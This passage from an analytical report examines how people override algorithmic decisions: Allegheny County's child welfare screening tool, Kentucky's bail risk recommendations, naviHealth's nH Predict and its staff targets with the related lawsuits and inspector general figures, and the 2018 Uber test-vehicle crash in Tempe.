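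The study's benchmark is the score the model would have produced with the right inputs, which can differ from a family's actual circumstances. Data on services give some independent support for the workers' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and to only 15% of the others. But the same agency decided who was offered services, and these figures don't cover the families whom workers screened out.

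### Racial disparities in the score and in decisions

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues concluded in a 2022 paper that the tool alone would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children than the workers did. The county then told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis, and that the identifiers they had used to count children contained errors. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) explain that they repeated the whole analysis with data the county supplied and published both sets of results.

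| Share of children screened in | Original data: Black / white | Gap | Revised data: Black / white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% / 51.0% | 20.0 points | 67.9% / 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% | 9.0 points | 50.2% / 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% | 11.3 points | 50.5% / 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main finding held up, but the last row of the table makes it less impressive, because the workers' gap was almost the same before the tool was introduced. The workers seem to have kept the tool from widening the disparity without doing much to narrow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor increased racial disparities.

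The comparison also depends on a hypothetical rule that the county would investigate every child the tool rated high risk. The figures for the tool alone match the shares of children rated high risk, a group that made up 58% of all children in the revised data. The county did not investigate all of them automatically, and a stricter rule would have produced a different gap. But the choice of rule probably does not account for the whole result. The tool put 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in its mandatory category. This gap of 11.7 points is larger than the workers' gap, although the category covers far fewer children.

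A smaller gap does not prove good judgement, either. A worker who tossed a coin would investigate Black and white children at equal rates but would be useless at protecting them. Comparing accuracy is the obvious next step, but the revised data reversed the result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%; in the revised analysis, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which was more accurate.

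They doubt that better data would settle it. An investigation can itself lead to a placement, so the score influences the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Workers also disagreed with what the tool was designed to predict. A worker may care most about whether a child is safe tonight, and placements over the following months or years don't measure how well she judged that.

A risk tool can also reduce bias in workers' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk tool reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children and rely less on a stereotype.

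### The tool today

The county still describes the tool as in use. The score now estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, and staff may respond with services or referrals instead of an investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The county has also changed the model since the period De-Arteaga and Stapleton studied. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) evaluated a score built with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The override rates from 2016 to 2018 may therefore no longer hold.

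The software preselects a screen-in under the "high-risk protocol". It now also preselects a screen-out under the "low-risk protocol", which applies if the score is between 1 and 12 and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and do so "regularly", according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

Workers in the earlier study were good at noticing scores that were too low, but a low score then came with no preselected answer. Low-risk cases now default to no investigation, so if a similar fault occurred, someone would have to reverse the default to get the child an investigation.

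When the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in the tool's flags, county officials responded that staff could override them, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. That is a fair reply for 2016 to 2018, because staff rejected more than a third of the flags. To support the same reply for the current version, officials would need to show how often supervisors override each default and for which families.

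### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. Money bail requires the defendant to post a sum before release, so people who cannot pay stay in jail. In Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours, and the judge decides in a few minutes.

During the call the officer could mention a risk level, an estimate of whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. It came from a checklist that added up points, mostly for criminal history. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. On 8 June 2011 House Bill 463 made the risk level a compulsory part of the conversation and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Albright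 (2025) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a judge could easily override the recommendation, since saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

The legislature was asking for a large change, since about 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report in *Roadblock to Reform*, published by the American Constitution Society, that the median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

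Albright finds more influence because she measures the kind of bail judges set rather than who got out. In about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, the new policy raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. Both findings can be true, because a judge can reject most recommendations and still be more lenient than before, and some defendants who no longer had to pay would have posted bail anyway.

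Kentucky also removed judges from the release decision for some low-level arrests. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that automatic release without bail cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and a 0.7-point rise in rearrests was not statistically significant. Because these were less serious cases, the results do not show what would happen if judges lost discretion over all cases. They do weaken the assumption that every release a judge would have blocked is dangerous.

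Black defendants benefited less from the recommendations. An earlier paper by Albright, from 2019, found that the racial gap in detention grew after the law and gave two reasons, according to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants would have gained more even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Among defendants at low and moderate risk, judges also overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In her slides on the later study, Albright reports the same pattern among defendants with identical scores.

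Defendants with the same score can have different cases, since the judge also hears about the alleged incident. But a reform intended to make bail more lenient for everyone at low or moderate risk helped one group less than the other, partly because of the judges' overrides.

### Judges elsewhere

Judges in New York City also often override release recommendations. Between 2021 and 2023, the city's assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies. Judges agreed in about half of the nonviolent cases and less than a third of the violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), a news report on research at John Jay College. The researchers conclude that the overrides widened racial disparities and led to unnecessary detention. The override rates alone cannot establish that the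 detention was unnecessary, because the recommendations may have been wrong.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang that compared judges with the algorithm, using decisions made in one American city from October 2016 to March 2020. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

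An average override rate hides large differences between judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A defendant's chance of release depends partly on which judge is on duty, and a common score was appealing partly because it could reduce that kind of luck.

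### What might explain the difference

The evidence from the two settings is not fully comparable, because De-Arteaga and colleagues knew which scores were wrong, while the Kentucky studies show how often judges departed from recommendations but not which recommendations were mistaken. The closest judicial equivalent to the Allegheny fault comes from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the sentences recommended by guidelines. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, so judges can also correct errors, though Albright notes that mistakes in both directions still affected sentences.

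The contrast on race arises partly because overrides had different effects in the two places. In Allegheny, overriding a flag meant leaving a family alone, and the flags fell more heavily on Black children. Overriding a third of the mandatory flags at random would have shrunk the gap from 11.7 points to 7.8, even if no worker had noticed any bias. In Kentucky, overriding the recommendation meant requiring money bail, so doing it more often for Black defendants widened the gap. Before praising or blaming the people who override a system, it helps to know what happens to people when its recommendation is followed and who receives that recommendation most.

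De-Arteaga and colleagues favour the explanation that call workers had independent information. The workers had spoken with the caller and could open the original records, which still contained the history missing from the calculation. They also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later may lack that experience, as may trainee doctors who have never worked without AI. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so they present them as likely but untested causes. They are also unsure how the lack of explanations from the tool affected the workers. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the records.

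The studies of judges fit this account. RAND found that judges who depart from a recommendation often do so because they penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. If the tool has already counted a defendant's record, a judge who overrides because of it is giving more weight to the same information. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judges who beat the algorithm seemed more likely to use relevant information that it lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is the closest to a test of whether independent information improves overrides.

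Allegheny's workers had less discretion to override a flag than Kentucky's judges, but they appear to have used it more wisely. They needed a supervisor's approval, while a judge only had to say two words on the phone. The approval step may have helped by making workers come up with a reason that would convince a colleague, but no study has compared overrides with and without it.

Workers and judges also had different limits on how cautious they could be. Allegheny could investigate only so many families, so workers had a reason to rank reports carefully. A judge can set money bail for as many defendants as she likes, while the jail, the county and the defendants' families bear the consequences. Albright and De-Arteaga each describe the limits in their own setting, but neither tests whether those limits affect the quality of overrides.

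Feedback may also matter. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when she detains someone who would have behaved well. A child welfare agency does learn when an investigation finds no need for services, although it may never learn about a child it wrongly screened out. These studies did not measure whether individual call workers heard how their cases ended and learned from it.

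The cost of a visible mistake has received the most direct test, in Albright's study of Kentucky. In her model the judge compares two expected costs to herself. Let m be the probability of misconduct if she releases the defendant without money bail, and M the blame she would face for it. Let d be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost to her of that detention. She sets money bail when

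d·D < m·M

Suppose that d is 50%, D is 1, m is 15% and M is 4. Money bail costs her 0.5 and release costs 0.6, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, M might fall to 3. Release then costs 0.45, and she chooses it, although her estimate of the risk has not changed. (These numbers are invented.)

Before Kentucky's law added a recommendation and required judges to consider the risk levels, officers could already tell judges those levels. If the recommendation mattered only as information, it should have changed nothing for judges who already used the levels. Some judges had not been using them, which complicates the comparison, but Albright estimates that judges had considered them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she finds that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants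 near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

This is good evidence that a recommendation influences judges beyond the information it provides, but weaker evidence that concern about blame is the reason. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature out of respect for its authority, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, and the test does not distinguish between these motives. Other evidence gives the blame explanation some support. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail, against the risk assessment, went on to kill. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, argues that judges use risk scores to manage their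 legitimacy, which also suggests that they care about how a decision will look later.

Fear of blame could also explain why the Allegheny workers corrected low scores more reliably than high ones, since a child's death after a screened-out call is the kind of mistake that makes the news. This is conjecture, because nobody has measured how much blame call workers expected or whether a supervisor's approval made them feel safer about screening out a flagged family.

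## Medicare Advantage denials: staff held to the algorithm's prediction

Unlike Kentucky's judges, who could easily override a bail recommendation, staff at naviHealth risked their jobs if they departed from an algorithm's prediction, according to former employees. The company manages nursing care for American health insurers. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported this in a 2023 series, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. UnitedHealth Group, which owns both naviHealth and the insurer UnitedHealthcare, denies using the algorithm to refuse care, and no court has yet decided who is right.

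### Paying for care after a hospital stay

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. About half of those eligible for full benefits choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer covers them. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, however much care that member needs. Federal inspectors see this as a potential incentive to deny care for profit, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

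Post-acute care is the nursing and therapy that patients receive after a hospital stay, often in a skilled nursing facility. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there if the patient spent three days in the hospital. Insurers have a legitimate reason to check these stays, because for decades nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and most people would rather recover at home.

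An insurer first decides whether to approve an admission (prior authorization) and later decides when to stop paying. The staff targets that STAT uncovered concern when payment stops. The federal appeals figures published this June cover admission decisions, so they cannot directly show the targets' effects.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates the hours of therapy and length of stay a patient will need, and a discharge date. A case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions about what the patient can do, such as how much trouble he has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The software bases its estimates on similar patients in a database of six million. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney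 disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

Several former employees told STAT that the algorithm's estimate was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. But an estimate based on similar patients will be too short for many who are sicker than average. Past stays are also a poor measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out that people leave nursing homes because their money runs out or their insurance is bad, and that these early departures also shape the predictions of an algorithm trained on their stays. NaviHealth said that its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so some of those stays may have ended because an insurer stopped paying. As of 2023, NaviHealth had published no study of the predictions' accuracy.

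The case manager gathers the records, runs the algorithm, and either presses for more days of coverage or recommends that payment stop. One of naviHealth's physician reviewers then decides whether to deny coverage.

### The 3% and 1% targets

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 the target was less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

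The two years may not be strictly comparable. The 2023 figure included short stays, in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document did not mention these. Including them makes the target easier to meet, because a patient with a 17-day prediction who is back in hospital after three days leaves the case manager 14 spare days for other patients.

Even so, 1% is a very narrow margin for one person's caseload. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, with a mean stay of 17 days, but the time each patient really needs typically differs from the prediction by about 8 days. For n patients, the total will then typically differ from the projected total by 8 / (17√n), as a share of that total. The table shows how often a case manager who gave every patient exactly the right number of days would still exceed the target. (The 8 days are invented, and the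 calculation assumes a normal distribution.)

| Patients counted together | Chance of exceeding 3% | Chance of exceeding 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 27, a caseload one case manager described | 37% | 46% |
| 400, perhaps a year's work | 10% | 34% |
| 10,000, a large part of the company | Almost none | 2% |

A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. The target would be reasonable as a company-wide check, since long and short stays largely cancel out over thousands of patients. But it also appeared in a document setting out a case manager's performance goals for 2023. A single case manager has too few patients for stays to even out in this way, so the target penalises managers who happen to have sicker patients.

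Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone. UnitedHealth said it considers many factors when it evaluates clinicians, not only how closely they match the projected stay.

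### What was left of the power to override

Formally, naviHealth's staff could override the prediction. A case manager could ask for more days, and a physician reviewer could grant them. But if the former employees are right, neither the case managers nor the physician reviewers met all of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

The case manager often knew the patient and could see that 17 days was too few, but she had to ask a physician to grant more, and the request counted against her if the physician agreed. The physician knew the patient mainly through the file. Lynch and two other case managers said that physicians refused most of their requests. When staff complained in 2021 that one reviewer kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the reviewer was not necessarily reading everything they wrote. Some of the patients involved still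 needed days of intravenous antibiotics. NaviHealth said that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its reviewers to read every document in a case.

Timing also favoured the prediction. NaviHealth told case managers to schedule their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date, which meant that someone had to interrupt the process to keep a patient longer. If a nurse at the facility objected that a patient was not safe to leave, a training document suggested asking why this patient would be any different from similar ones around the country. (NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.)

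The naviHealth target went further than the volume targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme, because it measured agreement with the algorithm. The target also makes the company's records harder to interpret. Case managers who expect trouble for disagreeing will stop asking for extra days, and the low rate of disagreement will then look like evidence that the predictions are accurate.

### UnitedHealth's reply

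NaviHealth told STAT that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" and described it as a guide that helps families and facilities plan care. UnitedHealth added that medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

A physician may well sign every denial, but the prediction's influence depends, as in the SCHUFA case, on how strongly the person who decides relies on it. At least one patient's records suggest heavy reliance. The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, although she could not dress herself or push a walker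 without help. A federal judge later called the decision speculative at best and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

Walter's case shows that a reviewer could treat the prediction as a reason for denial, but not how often this happened. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July that the subcommittee had documented ways insurers' employees may have been under pressure to follow machine recommendations. They also noted that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The timing suggests that use of the algorithm may have contributed to the increase, but the purchase also changed management, staffing and training.

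UnitedHealth has not published the most useful evidence, which would be how often physicians granted case managers' requests for extra days before the targets were introduced and how often they did so afterward.

### What the inspector general found

The best recent figures on denials come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (OIG). It covers skilled nursing facility admission requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Together they had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

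The insurers denied 12% of requests, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23% across insurers. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

At these rates, insurers would deny 120 of every 1,000 requests. Patients and providers would appeal about 22 of those denials, and insurers would reverse about 21 and uphold one. The other 98 or so would stand without an appeal.

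The share of all denials that were wrong may not be 95%, because the appealed cases are not a random sample. People are more likely to appeal if their case is strong or if a determined relative or hospital helps them. The denials that were never appealed could therefore be much sounder than those that were. They could also include strong cases of patients who were too ill or too isolated to appeal. The next table shows how much the overall error rate depends on these unappealed denials, assuming that every reversal means the original denial was wrong.

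| Share of the 98 untested denials that were wrong | Wrong denials among all 120 | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 (17%) | 100% |
| 25% | 45 (38%) | 45% |
| 50% | 70 (58%) | 29% |
| 95% | 114 (95%) | 18% |

A reversal on appeal does not necessarily mean the original denial was wrong. An appeal may supply a document that was missing from the original request. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* also suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to give in rather than let a case go to an independent reviewer. But KFF reports that appeals succeeded for only 36% of denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The 95% rate for nursing facilities still points to something wrong with the initial decisions there. The inspector general concludes only that some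 patients did not at first get approval for care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed are a concern.

### Do the figures measure AI?

HHS OIG does not mention AI in its summary of the review, and the figures do not show which decisions involved an algorithm. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* attributes naviHealth's record to its algorithm. LeadingAge represents nursing homes, which have money at stake, and naviHealth denies that the algorithm decides coverage.

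There are two further reasons for caution. First, according to one current and one former employee, naviHealth had used nH Predict to screen admission requests but stopped in the summer of 2023, about a year before the month the inspector general studied. Second, high reversal rates were not unique to naviHealth. If patients appealed its denials about as often as other denials, insurers must have reversed roughly 92% of the other appealed denials to produce an overall rate of 95%.

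Ordinary written rules can restrict staff as tightly as an algorithm. Until November 2023, naviHealth barred its front-line reviewers from approving skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Reviewers had to pass these requests to physicians, who usually refused them, according to employees. NaviHealth said the cases were complex enough to need a physician. In June 2024, after naviHealth had lifted the restriction, insurers and their contractors still denied 40% of requests from nursing-home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else.

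The well-known claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from a lawsuit and has the same weakness as the 95% figure. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed denials based on the algorithm won more than 90% of the time, according to Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023). They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. If both figures are right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and we would not know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. Even a complete count of wrong denials would not give the model's error rate, because it would leave out every patient whose predicted stay was long enough to avoid a denial.

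### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna

Two families filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealthcare paid for 19 days of therapy and then stopped, and that his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died. The families want to represent a class of members with similar claims. UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit.

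Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaces several state-law claims, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The families argue that the company broke this promise by using nH Predict instead.

The *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota opened the staff targets to discovery. UnitedHealth must hand over records dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations. It must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source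 code and data. The magistrate judge expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations.

In the most recent dispute, the families argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. A *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September records that the court let it add this defence and moved the deadline for the families' experts to 14 October. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had earlier set 31 December for the request to certify a class and December 2027 for trial readiness, but the September hearing may have moved those dates too.

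Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. The company says only physician medical directors issue its denials. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 15 October to ask for class certification and Humana until January to respond.

The case against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx. The plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the suit. A *Minute Order* (2026) from April gives the plaintiffs until 15 October to request class certification. If the allegation is true, the doctors had full authority to override the system but no time to do so, whereas naviHealth's case managers allegedly had a reason not to override theirs.

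### Rules on individual assessment

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on "the circumstances of the specific individual", and have barred them from relying on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case before the insurer denies care as unnecessary. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told STAT that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone; a clinician must reassess the patient first.

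These rules cover how an insurer reaches a decision but do not mention how it evaluates its staff. An insurer could have a physician review every patient individually and still reward case managers whose patients leave on the predicted day. But such a target could be evidence that the reviews were not really individual. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, makes a version of this argument based on *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 ruling against using blanket rules to deny nursing-home patients therapy. NaviHealth replies that its physicians assess each patient individually. CMS can audit insurers, fine them or stop them from enrolling members, but an auditor who reads only the patient files would not find a target in a performance plan.

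California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. Health plans may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make those decisions. A plan's software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, must not rely solely on group data, and must not replace clinicians' decisions. An algorithm that only matched patients to a database would have trouble meeting this standard.

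SB 1120 does not mention staff targets either. Its ban on supplanting clinicians gives a regulator a better argument against them, because a case manager who must stay within 1% of a prediction has little left to decide. But the law probably does not help Medicare Advantage members, because federal law displaces most state regulation of their plans. For these members, the contract claim in Minnesota has so far done more to bring the targets under scrutiny than either set of rules, because it has led to a court order to disclose the personnel records.

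### Can appeals replace override by staff?

When a patient appeals the end of payment, an outside contractor and later a judge can hear the case. Neither has a length-of-stay target, which gives appeals one clear advantage over review by naviHealth's own staff. Some patients still lose. In Judith Sullivan's case, a judge sided with UnitedHealthcare even though her care team thought she was not ready to go home.

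As with Colorado's right to human review, however, an appeal happens only if the affected person asks for one, and she may not know what to challenge. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself. LeadingAge reports that appeals over admission took six days on average, while the patient waited in hospital. Patients already in a nursing home have to leave or risk paying for each further day. Dolores Millam stayed after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of her broken leg, and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled in her favour.

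Patients who win an appeal may be denied again. Gloria Bent successfully appealed two denials of her husband's care after brain surgery. A third denial came days later, and she lost that appeal. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that naviHealth could restart its review, and that another denial almost always followed. NaviHealth said repeat denials can have good reasons, such as the completion of a wheelchair ramp, but that it sometimes disagrees with the outside contractor. In their July letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how often this happens.

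Appeals also do little to discourage wrong denials. The inspector general found that patients appealed 18% of denials and insurers reversed 95% of those. At these rates, insurers avoid paying for about 83% of the stays they deny (1 − 0.18 × 0.95), even if every denial is wrong. The real saving is smaller because insurers may have to cover home care or a return to hospital instead, but losing 95% of appeals still costs them little when so few people appeal.

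Reversals could make up for some of this if insurers used them to correct their initial decisions. But Lynch said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing and asked whether she was finding out why. Lynch took this to mean that she should have explained the prediction better. NaviHealth said it asks patients about their appeals to understand unresolved problems and improve its services. However, when managers judge staff by the number of appeals, staff can lower that number by persuading patients not to appeal, which leaves the denials uncorrected.

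Someone independent has to review a random sample of the untested denials to find out how many are wrong. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files and has recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. CMS has not clearly accepted or rejected the inspector general's recommendations.

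## Uber and Tesla crashes: responsibility when there is little time to override

A person overseeing an automated car may have only a second or two to override it, sometimes less time than the car needs to stop, whereas an insurer can reverse a wrong denial weeks later. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its operator was looking down towards her phone. A year later a Tesla driver in Florida bent to look for his phone, and his car killed a woman at the roadside. Investigators in the Uber case and a jury in the Tesla case found that the company had contributed, as well as the person at the wheel.

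### The Tempe crash second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when the Uber vehicle hit her. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an automated driving system that it had built and was testing, so it was both developer and deployer. The overseer, Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

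The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except that most distances are estimates based on the speeds it lists.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance left | What happened |
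|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | 375 feet | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | 350 feet | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | 45 mph | 325 to 265 feet | The system changes this to an unknown object, then back to a vehicle, and predicts that neither will move |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | 243 feet | The car leaves a curve; the system expects the "vehicle" to continue along the next lane |
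| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | 235 to 165 feet | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | 160 feet | The system classifies Herzberg as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | 90 feet | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | 73 feet | The system sees a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
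| About 1 | 43 mph | 60 feet | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | 12 feet | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | 1 foot | Vasquez starts to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep to that lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to look out for them.

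Even after the system recognised the danger, it did not brake hard. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and braking within this limit could no longer prevent the collision. In such an emergency, the system held off braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and the operator could take over, because Uber wanted to prevent violent braking at false alarms. But the system did not alert Vasquez when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could avoid the crash completely, not just to reduce the impact.

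### How much time the operator had

Whether a driver can stop in time depends on her reactions as well as the brakes. Let D be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed, r the time she takes to notice and react, and a the rate at which the car slows. She can stop in time only if

D > v·r + v² / (2a)

The first term on the right is the distance the car covers before Vasquez brakes, and the second is the braking distance. Police put the car's average braking at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. The next table shows the longest reaction time that would still have let her stop, based on this figure.

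| Moment | Distance left | Braking distance | Longest reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car leaves the curve | 243 feet | 73 feet | 2.6 seconds |
| The system recognises the emergency | 73 feet | 68 feet | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| Vasquez looks up | 60 feet | 66 feet | Too late to stop |
| The alert sounds | 12 feet | 60 feet | Too late to stop |

The car travelled about 12 feet (3.6 metres) in the 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact, which was too little time for anyone to respond usefully. Vasquez had looked up before the alert. Reacting instantly at that point would probably not have stopped the car in time, but it would have made the impact much slower.

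An attentive operator would have had a real chance to respond in time. The NTSB's own, more cautious method puts the latest moment for full braking at 1.9 seconds after the car left the curve. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Nothing blocked the view. In a police test four nights later, an officer in the same car could see a pedestrian in dark clothes from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

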